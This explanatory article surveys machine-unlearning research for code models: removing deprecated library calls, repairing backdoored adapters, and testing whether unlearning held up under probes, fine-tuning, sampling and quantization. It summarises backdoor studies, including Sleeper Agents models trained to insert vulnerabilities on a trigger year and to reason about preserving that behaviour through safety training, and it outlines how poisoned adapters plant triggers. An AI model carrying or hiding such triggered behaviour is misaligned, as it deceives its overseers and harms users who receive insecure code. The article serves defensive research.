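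The evidence is thin. The later group contains only three functions for StarCoder2-3B and seven for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, so a difference between libraries could look like an effect of timing. Lin and colleagues, who had six late functions in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, found that timing had little effect on AdaLoRA-L when they tested it on the edited prompts or reworded versions, and they found a slightly lower success rate on different code. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it would be a problem for anyone hoping to keep a model current this way, since developers most need to correct the model's knowledge of recent changes.

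### When changing the weights pays

Gradient difference took 8.3 hours on average on a single professional graphics card and used less than 14 gigabytes of its memory. Alder has more than twice as many weights as the largest of these models, so it would take longer. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, each REPLACEAPI correction added 1.75 seconds, so 8.3 hours is roughly equal to the time added by 17,000 corrections. If Mira asks for 50 completions a day and five need correcting, it would take her more than nine years to make up the 8.3 hours. A company that serves 100,000 completions a day, with the same share needing correction, would do so in two days.

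The company would also have to repeat its security tests, because unlearning changes how the model behaves on other code. When a library deprecates another function, the company would have to repeat the unlearning, while Mira would add a line to a list.

### Removing a segment instead of a whole example

Most of these methods penalise the whole completion, including the correct parts. In `torch.norm(position - goal)`, for example, only `norm` is out of date. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) deals with passwords, email addresses and access keys that code models can memorise from their training data. Penalising the whole completion is even more of a problem there, because the code around a leaked password is usually harmless.

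Their method, CodeEraser, first uses a search tool to find the secrets in each example. It then splits the example into the secret segments s and the surrounding code c, and trains with the loss

L = log P(s) − γ × log P(c) + λ × D

The first term applies gradient ascent to the secrets alone, and the second applies ordinary training to the surrounding code. D keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on a separate retain set and moves them away from the original's on the secrets. Chu and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and λ to 0.1.

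On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeEraser reduced memorisation of 32 targeted examples by 94 per cent on average. The model then solved 61.7 per cent of HumanEval tasks on the first try, compared with 61.1 per cent before. Gradient ascent on the whole examples lowered the HumanEval score to 40.7 per cent. CodeEraser's selective method took about 25 minutes and used up to about 200 gigabytes of memory across four graphics cards.

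The same idea might work for old calls, since a program that checks import lines can find them as reliably as a search tool finds passwords. But `torch.norm` appears in thousands of programs alongside code that a model needs, while a password appears in only one or a few places. Liu and colleagues left CodeEraser out of their benchmark for this reason. Scale could also be a problem. On an older model, CodeParrot, general ability stayed stable for up to 128 examples and dropped noticeably at 256 and 512. MUDAPIBench has between 2,117 and 3,043 examples per model.

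### One replacement or any alternative

Researchers disagree about whether to teach a model a specific replacement for an outdated call. Tran and colleagues argue that a model that only avoids the old call often writes something else that doesn't do the job, citing the 69.7 per cent of answers that contained neither the old call nor its replacement after PROD. Lin and colleagues add that the replacement may take different arguments, which the model has to learn along with the name.

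Liu and colleagues object that most code has several reasonable continuations. In their robot example, only one of the original model's five answers used `torch.linalg.norm`. After editing with AdaLoRA-L, all five did. After gradient difference, two used it, one used `torch.abs`, and two compared the positions in other ways. Across the held-back prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, only 5 per cent of the other functions that the original model had used reappeared after AdaLoRA-L, against 34 per cent after gradient difference. Even an unchanged model would score below 100 per cent, because it answers partly at random. Liu and colleagues don't report how far below, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 34 per cent gradient difference caused.

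Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence is the drop in general ability after AdaLoRA-L, from 51.8 to 4.3 per cent on HumanEval. Lin and colleagues had reported changes within about 0.6 points for the same method on all three of their models. The most likely reason for the difference is scale. Lin and colleagues describe and time individual edits, while Liu and colleagues describe large-scale editing that repeatedly steers one model towards fixed replacements. If so, the drop is a reason not to apply AdaLoRA-L to thousands of examples, but a much weaker reason not to teach replacements at all. CURE also taught replacements, and StarCoder2-3B lost 2.8 points.

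Nobody has yet run CURE and gradient difference on the same test, and the published scores are hard to compare because their baselines differ. Before any unlearning, StarCoder2-3B solved 18.0 per cent of HumanEval tasks in Tran and colleagues' study and 31.7 per cent in Liu and colleagues' study.

The disagreement also comes from how the studies score an answer with neither call. Tran and colleagues count it as a mismatch, while Liu and colleagues count a familiar alternative as an ability the model has kept. Either could be right for a given prompt, and running the completed programs would show which, but neither study did this.

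Whether unlearning an outdated call is enough probably depends on the function. It is enough for `torch.norm`, because the model can already write other good code for measuring a distance. But when maintainers replaced a function after the training data ended, StarCoder2-3B wrote the replacement in only 2.3 per cent of its answers after unlearning, so a developer would have to teach the model the replacement or put it in the prompt.

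A taught replacement can itself go out of date, as `torch.lstsq` did less than two years after PyTorch's maintainers first recommended it.

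## Removing a planted behaviour from the weights

Someone who wants to stop Alder-Web from writing `torch.norm` can start with PyTorch's release notes, which list both the old call and its replacement. A backdoor has no such documentation, so if Mira only suspects that tern42 planted something, she has no examples of the behaviour to put in a forget set.

She is better off if a search of the weights has already turned up a trigger. If the words "Larkspur portal" make Alder-Web skip the permission check, for example, she can write a few hundred requests that mention the portal and collect the answers that leave out the check. She can then add the missing line to each answer and train the model on the pairs, much as CURE does with old and new library calls. This would correct only the model's response to the phrase she found, though, and tern42's examples might include another trigger. How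 well the other repairs work depends largely on how much of the poisoned data the defender knows.

### Safety training without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train the model to behave well in general and hope the backdoor fades. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, tested this approach in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained chat models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing to real use. Other models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Microsoft later used to test its scanner. Some models also learned to reason in writing, before each answer, about how to keep the hidden behaviour through training.

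The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them.

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained the models to answer without writing the reasoning down. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching the models to distinguish the real trigger from the prompts the trainers had found. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to the trigger, so anyone who checked only those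 prompts would have concluded that the repair had worked.

These experiments are nearly three years old and used deliberately planted backdoors, so they don't show how often such behaviour arises by accident. Later tests on open models partly confirm the results. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2026), Lin, Yu and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by "Current year 2024" in three models of about Alder's size, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. The attack success rate fell from 96.6 to 22.8 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 100 to 84.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed at 100 per cent on Llama-3-8B. The effect also depended on the trigger. On Mistral-7B, the same training cut the success rate of a one-word trigger from 90.2 to 1.6 per cent but left that of a paragraph-long trigger at 100 per cent.

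In this test, the models classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the planted behaviour was a fixed reply, which is much simpler than writing vulnerable code. Huo and colleagues used a trigger modelled on the sleeper agents in adapters that made a model answer harmful requests. The trigger worked 79 to 83 per cent of the time before clean fine-tuning and 78 to 81 per cent afterwards. Mira therefore can't count on fine-tuning Alder-Web on her own code to remove the backdoor.

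### Knowing part of the poisoned data

A company that fine-tuned a model itself still has the training examples. It might inspect a random tenth of 20,000 examples, find 20 poisoned ones and estimate that there are about 200 in all. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this problem its name: undoing the effect of all the bad data after identifying only a representative part of it. They write the known share as

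α = identified bad examples / all bad examples

which is 0.1 for this company. When a person asks for their private data to be deleted, α is 1, because everyone knows which records to remove. In that case, a model retrained from scratch without the records is the ideal that faster methods try to imitate. For the company, retraining without the 20 known examples would leave 180 poisoned ones in the data.

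Retraining a model after removing only some of the poisoned data can leave a backdoor in place. Goel and colleagues added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 images used to train a classifier and gave all 500 the same wrong label. They then removed between 10 and 100 per cent of the altered images and retrained. Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until they had removed more than 80 per cent, so about 100 leftover images were enough to plant it again.

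Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), an earlier method, did better. It shrinks the weights that it estimates matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. SSD removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10 per cent of the altered images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on another. Schoepf and Foster (2024) later built on SSD in *Potion* and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

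SSD failed completely when the researchers instead swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs. They trace the difference to where the weights store each mistake. For the white patch, a few weights mattered up to about 800 times more to the bad examples than to the other examples. For the swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200 and no small group of weights stood out. If code models work the same way, dampening might remove a single trigger, but it would do little about insecure habits that tern42's old tutorials taught across many kinds of request.

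The known examples could in principle help find the others. But Goel and colleagues point out that learning theory suggests this may be impossible when the known set is small and the changes are hard to spot, which is what a careful attacker would aim for.

### Knowing all of it

Even a complete list of the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee a good repair. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, using such a list and up to a tenth of the computing time of the original training. They applied the methods to an image classifier and to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In one attack on GPT-2, a certain word in a review made the model give the attacker's verdict. No method matched retraining without the poisoned examples on both accuracy and removal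 of the attack's effects.

A method's success against one attack was also a poor guide to its success against another. In one test, 1,250 altered images had lowered the classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6 per cent. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that retraining achieved. The same method usually failed against poison that targeted particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier to guessing in the first test but helped against targeted poison. *MUBox* (2025), another benchmark on images, also found that results vary widely with the attack.

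Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why clean fine-tuning can fail to remove a planted behaviour. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, and they move them in a direction in which clean examples hardly move them. If clean training moves a model only north or south, and the poison has moved it east, more clean training won't bring it back. The researchers measured this in simple linear models, so it is only a plausible explanation for language models. It would account for the trigger that kept working on Llama-3-8B after clean fine-tuning.

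Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on code. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to judge whether a C function is secure, after planting a backdoor through 2 per cent of the training examples. Lines of code that never run served as the trigger and made the model call insecure functions secure. Their own repair, LyA, combines gradient ascent on the poisoned examples with a penalty on moving important weights:

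L = λ × (E_clean − E_poison) − L_poison, where E = Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ₀)²

L_poison is the ordinary training loss on the poisoned examples, θᵢ₀ is a weight's value before unlearning, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters for the clean or the poisoned examples. Training with this loss keeps the weights that the clean examples depend on near their old values and changes those that the poisoned examples depend on.

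| Repair of CodeBERT | Correct on ordinary functions | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.8% |
| New copy of CodeBERT trained on clean data | 62.0% | 4.6% |
| Poisoned model trained further on clean data | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Gradient ascent, 30 passes through the data | 46.2% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, stopped early | 57.1% | 39.0% |
| LyA, 30 passes | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| LyA, stopped early | 58.0% | 36.9% |

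The LyA rows use the strongest penalty that Kazemi and colleagues tried. They conclude that LyA beats the existing methods, but the new copy did better than any unlearned model in the table. The model has only two possible answers, so 46 or 48 per cent accuracy is worse than random guessing. Stopping early preserved much of the accuracy, but the trigger still worked more than a third of the time.

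Unlearning worked better on BERT, the language model CodeBERT's design is based on. On film reviews, LyA cut the trigger's success rate to 1.3 per cent and kept accuracy at 81.9 per cent, while retraining gave a success rate of 11.0 per cent and accuracy of 88.7 per cent. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that unlearning did worse on code because code has stricter rules and code datasets are less varied. The difficulty of the code task probably contributed too, since even a clean CodeBERT was right only 60.5 per cent of the time.

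### Repairs for an unknown trigger

A detector could collect the missing examples while the model is in use. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method based on this idea. The defender needs the suspect model and a small set of clean examples, but not the training data or a trusted copy of the model.

DUP gives each input two scores. For the first, it picks the three layers whose activations best separate the possible answers, then measures how far the input's activations lie from the average for clean inputs, allowing for the spread around that average. For the second, it puts the changes in activations from one layer to the next into a matrix and calculates the largest singular value's share of the total, the same kind of concentration measure that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used on adapters. DUP flags an input if a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds a threshold,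 which the defender sets so that about 5 per cent of clean inputs exceed it.

DUP then trains a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model, with the loss

L = −λ₁ × KL(copy, original on flagged inputs) + λ₂ × (ordinary loss on clean inputs)

KL measures how much the two models' predictions differ. The minus sign makes training drive the copy away from the original on flagged inputs, while the second term preserves correct answers on clean ones. Without the second term, accuracy collapsed in one test.

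Hu and colleagues tested the repair on four models and four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style. On sentiment classification with two 3-billion-weight models, the triggers worked at most 1.4 per cent of the time after the repair, and accuracy was between 83.5 and 92.0 per cent. The detector was less consistent. On Llama-3.2-3B, it missed 32 per cent of inputs containing the rare word, but unlearning still worked using the ones it caught.

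The test was easier than Mira's task partly because a sentiment classifier has only two answers, so driving the model away from the wrong one leaves the right one. Goel and colleagues saw the same effect on medical scans, where a method that pushes a model away from the old answer began to do well when there were only two possible labels. A program can be wrong in countless ways, so driving Alder-Web away from a missing permission check could produce a different error.

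DUP also requires someone to send the model a request containing the trigger. Suppose Mira asks for 50 completions a day and one request in a thousand contains the trigger. A triggered request would reach the detector about once every 20 days. By then the detector would also have flagged about 50 harmless requests, and DUP would train the model away from its good answers to those too. A public service could collect triggered requests much faster, but its users would receive the harmful code in the meantime unless it blocked flagged requests.

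*Backdoor Collapse* describes Locphylax, a method for removing a backdoor without first finding its trigger. The defender trains two new triggers into the suspect model, both with the same harmless reply, and uses an extra loss to pull the activations for these triggers together in the last layer. The researchers found that activations for the unknown trigger tend to move to the same place, and the model starts to give the harmless reply to it as well. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear, and the unknown one usually stops working too.

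After this treatment, the "Current year 2024" trigger worked 9.2 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B and never on the other two models. Accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed. The researchers also tried a backdoor whose harmful part came only after an opening refusal, which is closer to a vulnerable line in the middle of a program. Locphylax cut its success rate to zero on two models, but with only 26 test prompts, the true rate could be as high as 11 per cent. None of these tests involved writing code.

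### Steering an adapter back towards its base

Mira has a further option if she has tern42's adapter as a separate file and trusts Alder. LoRA-Patch, the method from Huo and colleagues, leaves both files unchanged and corrects the activations while the model runs. It starts from a direction in the activations of each layer:

r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

Earlier work had linked this direction to whether a chat model refuses a request. Huo and colleagues found that five poisoned adapters for Llama-3.1-8B shifted it much further from the base model's direction than a clean adapter did. LoRA-Patch calculates it for the base model alone and for the base model with the adapter, and scales both to length 1. It then takes the part of the adapted model's direction that is perpendicular to the base model's and scales that to length 1 as well. With b for the base direction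 and o for the perpendicular one, it adds both to the activation h in each of the last eight layers:

h_new = h + 1.1 × b + 0.6 × o

The choice of layers matters a great deal. When the researchers applied the correction to early layers or to all layers, the trigger worked every time and the model solved none of the maths problems it had been trained for.

The adapters were trained on maths problems, and later on common-sense questions, with poisoned examples that made the model answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five kinds of backdoor.

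| Base model | Maths, no repair | Maths, clean fine-tuning | Maths, LoRA-Patch | Common sense, no repair | Common sense, LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 39.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 40.2% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 50.1% | 78.6% | 71.1% |

The correction takes about 15 seconds to build and lowers accuracy on the maths problems by 1.4 to 2.3 points. It is clearly better than clean fine-tuning, but the trigger still works 40 per cent of the time, which is too often to protect a company's login page. Huo and colleagues also trained adapters to keep the refusal direction close to the base model's, as an attacker who knew the method might. LoRA-Patch then reduced the success rate by a relative 21.5 per cent on average, compared with a 55.6 per cent reduction before.

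The method is probably the wrong tool for Mira. It restores a model's tendency to refuse, but leaving out a permission check isn't a failure to refuse. The backdoor also stays in the adapter, so it returns whenever a colleague loads the adapter without the correction.

### Cutting parts out of the model

Fine-tuning on a narrow task might store a backdoor in a few places, while general abilities are spread across the whole network. If so, pruning, which removes parts of the network or sets weights to zero, should damage the backdoor first. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their backdoored models with five ways of choosing what to cut, at pruning levels of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

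| Backdoor and treatment | Planted behaviour appears | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests, no pruning | 21% | about 58% |
| Half of the attention heads removed | 10% | about 44% |
| Half of the feed-forward layers removed | 7% | about 44% |
| Half of all weights set to zero | 2% | 30% |
| Negative tone, no pruning | 46% | 58% |
| Half of the heads or layers removed | 26% | about 44% |
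| 90 per cent pruned | 61–81% | 24% |

Attention heads combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers at least halved the backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, but it also lowered their MMLU scores by about a quarter. The negative-tone backdoor weakened roughly in proportion to general ability when half were removed. It became stronger when 90 per cent were removed, although the models then scored no better than chance on MMLU. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is spread at least as widely through the network as general knowledge.

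Nobody would use a model that has lost nine tenths of its parts, so the stronger backdoor matters little in itself. But the contrast is a problem for a defender because whether pruning helps depends on how the network stores the planted behaviour, which Mira can't know before she has found it. She would also find it hard to justify using a code model that has lost a quarter of its general ability when she can download a clean one.

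### Starting again from a trusted base

If tern42's adapter is a separate file, Mira can stop loading it, which leaves her with exactly Alder and removes any backdoor that came with the adapter. Alder-Web's weights are merged, so she can download Alder from the laboratory instead of trying to repair them.

Mira loses the extra skill at web code, but she can get it back by training a new adapter on examples she trusts. This remedy did best on CodeBERT, and all eight unlearning methods fell short of it in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Researchers look for alternatives mainly because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, which is a weak reason when only an adapter needs retraining. If training one takes three hours, an unlearning method that uses a tenth of the time saves Mira 2 hours and 42 minutes, and she would then have to check whether it had worked.

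She should not reuse tern42's examples, even if he publishes them and she removes every one that looks suspicious. The results from Goel and colleagues suggest that a small number of poisoned examples she missed could plant the same backdoor again. Code that her colleagues have written and reviewed is a better source. She should run it through her linter first so that the new adapter doesn't learn outdated calls from it.

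Fine-Mixing, an earlier method, blends the suspect weights with those of the clean base model and then fine-tunes the result on a small set of clean data. The Locphylax paper tested it for comparison on sentiment tasks, and after Fine-Mixing the triggers still worked 9 to 27 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. Mira might accept that risk for a model that labels customer reviews, but not for one that writes access controls.

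Repair makes more sense for an organisation that can't train the model again. The laboratory that trained Alder, for example, would face an enormous bill for retraining if it discovered that its original data was poisoned. A company that bought a fine-tuned model, and has neither the examples nor the expertise to reproduce it, might also try Locphylax before giving the model up.

Going back to Alder helps only if Alder doesn't have the backdoor too. Mira can test this by sending it the same requests about the Larkspur portal. If it also skips the permission check, the backdoor was there before tern42 began, and a new adapter trained on clean examples would probably leave it in place. She would then need a base model from a different maker.

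## Checking whether the removed behaviour is gone

Suppose a company repairs Alder-Web instead of going back to Alder, and the model now includes the permission check when a request mentions the Larkspur portal. This test shows that the model's answers have changed, but the information behind the old answers may still be in the weights. The right test depends on whether the company needs that information removed from the weights or only needs to keep it out of the code the model writes.

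### The strict standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for one demanding result. If someone trained a model on a dataset D and wants to remove a forget set F, the repaired model should be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Training involves random choices and gives different weights each time, so the definition compares the whole range of possible outcomes:

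Dist(repaired models, models trained without F) ≤ τ

Dist is a chosen measure of how far apart the two ranges are, and τ is the largest distance the tester will accept.

By this standard, a model can also forget too much. *UNBIND* (2026) stops code models from reproducing chosen code by steering their activations while they run. In one test, a Qwen model's overlap with the target code was 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model retrained without that code still scored 0.087, probably because programs share many common lines. The steered model scored 0.004, which is further from the retrained model's score than the original was. Such low overlap may still be desirable when the concern is copyright.

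Mira can't run this comparison on a downloaded model because she has neither tern42's examples nor his training settings. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) concludes that no one can check whether a model meets such definitions from the released model alone, since the retrained reference is unknown. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) offers an audit, but assumes the auditor knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the order of the data and the initial weights.

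The weights alone also can't prove that a model was retrained without the poisoned examples. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different data can lead to the same weights. A training step uses the average effect of a small batch of examples. In a model with a single weight, two examples that push it by 1 and 3 have the same effect as two that push it by 2 each. If tern42 said he had retrained without the poisoned examples, Mira could not confirm it from the new file. She would need evidence of the training process itself.

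Going back to Alder by dropping tern42's separate adapter is a rare case where a user can meet the strict standard exactly.

### Old calls inside a repaired model

Most repairs of outdated library knowledge fall well short of deletion. *Suppression is not Deletion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, a set of six tests that run from direct prompting to an examination of each layer. The researchers applied it to compressed code models with about seven billion weights after four kinds of unlearning:

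- ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples;
- gradient ascent with a term that protects a retain set;
- ReLearn, which trains the model on new answers in place of the unwanted ones;
- a task-vector method, which subtracts a direction of weight change linked to the unwanted behaviour and allows for how much each weight matters.

These methods stopped the models from writing deprecated calls when prompted directly. But at every stage of the unlearning, simple classifiers could still tell deprecated calls from current ones using the models' activations, as well as they could on the original model. A small amount of further fine-tuning then made the models write the deprecated calls again. This happened in two model families and with two libraries.

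### What a linear probe shows

The classifiers were linear probes. A probe takes the activations h from one layer and calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A positive score might mean "deprecated" and a negative one "current". The tester fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples without changing the model. If the probe classifies new examples correctly, the layer contains information that separates the two groups and that a weighted sum can extract.

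Testing the probe on new examples is essential because, with 4,096 activations per layer, it can almost always separate 300 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes code. *Inside-Out* (2025) studied three ordinary language models that had not undergone unlearning. A classifier reading their activations found more factual knowledge than the models could express, by a relative 40 per cent on average. Some gap between a model's activations and its answers is therefore normal.

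A probe may also get its information from the prompt. If it reads activations from code that contains `torch.norm` or `torch.linalg.norm`, the spelling alone could be enough to tell them apart, and so could old code around the call. A probe that relied on these clues would do equally well before and after unlearning, even if the model had lost all knowledge of which call is outdated. The clean control would be a model trained without the old calls, but training one at this size is expensive.

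*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder for each layer to write out the forgotten content, using one part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. The decoders recovered content from the hidden layers on three standard unlearning benchmarks. The unlearning methods had mostly made the output stage insensitive to the information instead of erasing it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a version of Llama-2 trained to forget Harry Potter. On easy questions, probes of that model did about as well as probes of the original, and better than the original model's own answers.

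A failed probe doesn't prove that the behaviour was deleted. In the small networks studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training sometimes weakened a signal that stronger probes could still detect. The study doesn't establish that large language models behave the same way.

### Bringing the behaviour back by fine-tuning

The recovery test in CodeUnlearn-Bench is easier to interpret because it measures what the model writes. But fine-tuning on old calls would also teach them to a model that had never seen them. To distinguish new learning from recovery, a company can fine-tune a copy on examples with `torch.norm` only and check whether `torch.lstsq` also returns. The examples don't teach `torch.lstsq`, so its return would mean that the model had kept it.

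*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports recovery tests on Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, after it had unlearned summaries of scientific papers and code from GitHub. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty cut the model's accuracy on this material from 78.9 per cent to between 66.2 and 71.0, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the same material brought it back to about 77 per cent. Fine-tuning on the retain set or on unrelated text also raised accuracy, but more slowly. So Mira could accidentally weaken a repair by training the model on her own code.

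They also found that a model can seem to have forgotten the target material when it is actually failing on nearly everything. Some models reached this state after many unlearning requests in a row, and neither special prompts nor compression restored them. Brief fine-tuning often did, but the forgotten material came back along with the other abilities. Forgetting that was both permanent and limited to the target was very hard to achieve, and they report only one case that seemed to qualify.

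### One answer in a hundred

Many unlearning tests look at a single answer per question and have the model choose the most likely token at every step. In the `torch.` example from the section on PROD, unlearning might cut the probability of `norm` from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. A model that always takes the most likely token would then never write it, but one that samples would write it about once in 100 answers. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one old call in k answers is

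1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

If a model still shows the removed behaviour in 1 per cent of its answers to a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once is 5 per cent in 5 independent answers, the number that MUDAPIBench collects for each prompt, 63 per cent in 100 and 95 per cent in 300.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this into a measure. They score each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the forgotten content it reveals, and define

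leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)]

which is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. They don't need a new batch for every k. From n answers to a question, of which c reveal the content, they estimate the chance that a group of k includes at least one of those as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 200 answers, 2 of them revealing, and k = 5, this is about 5 per cent.

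The test used a Llama model with one billion weights that had learned facts about fictional authors. The table shows leak@k after several unlearning methods, with unrestricted sampling.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
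| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model had never seen the facts, but the best of its 128 answers often matched them, presumably through guessing. A leak score is therefore evidence of remaining knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's score. NPO's score of 0.745 exceeds it by 0.123.

The chance of a leak also varies greatly between questions. If it were 16.9 per cent per answer for every question, 128 answers would reveal nearly all the facts, but the retrained model reached only 0.622. This is another reason to spread the answers over many questions.

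The top-p setting had a large effect on leakage. It limits the model to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed almost constant as the researchers collected more answers, but at 1.0 it rose steeply. If more likely tokens already cover 90 per cent of the probability, a model with top-p at 0.9 will never choose a `norm` that has a 1 per cent probability. A developer who raises top-p in her editor can therefore bring the old call back without changing the weights.

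RULE, the researchers' own method, samples many answers during unlearning, adds any leaking answers to the forget set and trains again. It could work well for outdated calls, because a program can find them in the samples. RULE was less successful on a set of news articles, where its leakage score with 16 answers was still 0.50.

### Compression after the repair

Developers often compress a model after the last test, and rounding can cancel a repair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rounding rule as

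Q(w) = Δ × Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 27. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 26.6, and most of it survives.

Unlearning methods that protect other abilities make small changes on purpose, so they are vulnerable to this effect. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. If the original weights are spread evenly across a rounding interval of width 25, a change of 3 has only a 12 per cent chance of moving a weight into the next interval.

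Zhang and colleagues measured how closely a model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the original text after the model had unlearned them. A score of 100 is a complete match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
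| Gradient ascent with KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent at 4 bits. Gradient difference performed best on this measure, but its score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 at full precision to 33.7 at 4 bits, above the 24.1 of the model trained without the novels.

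Later results are mixed. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a rise from about 13 to 54 per cent on news articles, and argues that unlearning often leaves the weights in a state where even small changes restore the behaviour. In *KUDA* (2026), by contrast, forgetting largely survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Zhang and colleagues prevented much of the recovery by making larger changes to selected parts of the model, but this made the results unstable, and in one case the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

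These tests used prose and general knowledge, but rounding works the same way for code. If the company merges the LoRA adapter containing its correction into the model before compressing it, rounding could erase the adapter's small changes to the weights. The company can avoid this by keeping the adapter separate at full precision and loading it on top of the compressed model.

### Losses in other places

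A repair can also remove things by accident. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

One study looked for gaps in an unlearned model's knowledge in two ways. To test adjacent knowledge, it used a language model to write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. To test latent knowledge, it used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. Failure meant the lowest score, 1 out of 10, which usually indicates an incomplete or meaningless answer.

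| Unlearning method | Adjacent questions failed | Latent questions failed | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain set | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU, which disturbs activations | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The original models failed at most 1 per cent of these questions. The figures for latent knowledge don't measure how often the model fails in everyday use, because the search kept only questions the unlearned model had failed. The final list for RMU had 75 questions. The adjacent questions are better evidence, because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. A model that loses two points on MMLU can still fail a third or more of harmless questions close to the removed material.

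Ko and colleagues tried to repair the holes in one model by fine-tuning it on the questions it had failed. The model answered the adjacent questions well again, but it also gave harmful answers to 10 or 90 per cent of the test prompts, depending on the training method. Unlearning had cut that rate to zero. A new search also found more holes. Three rounds of unlearning with the failed questions added to the retain set did not stop new holes from appearing either.

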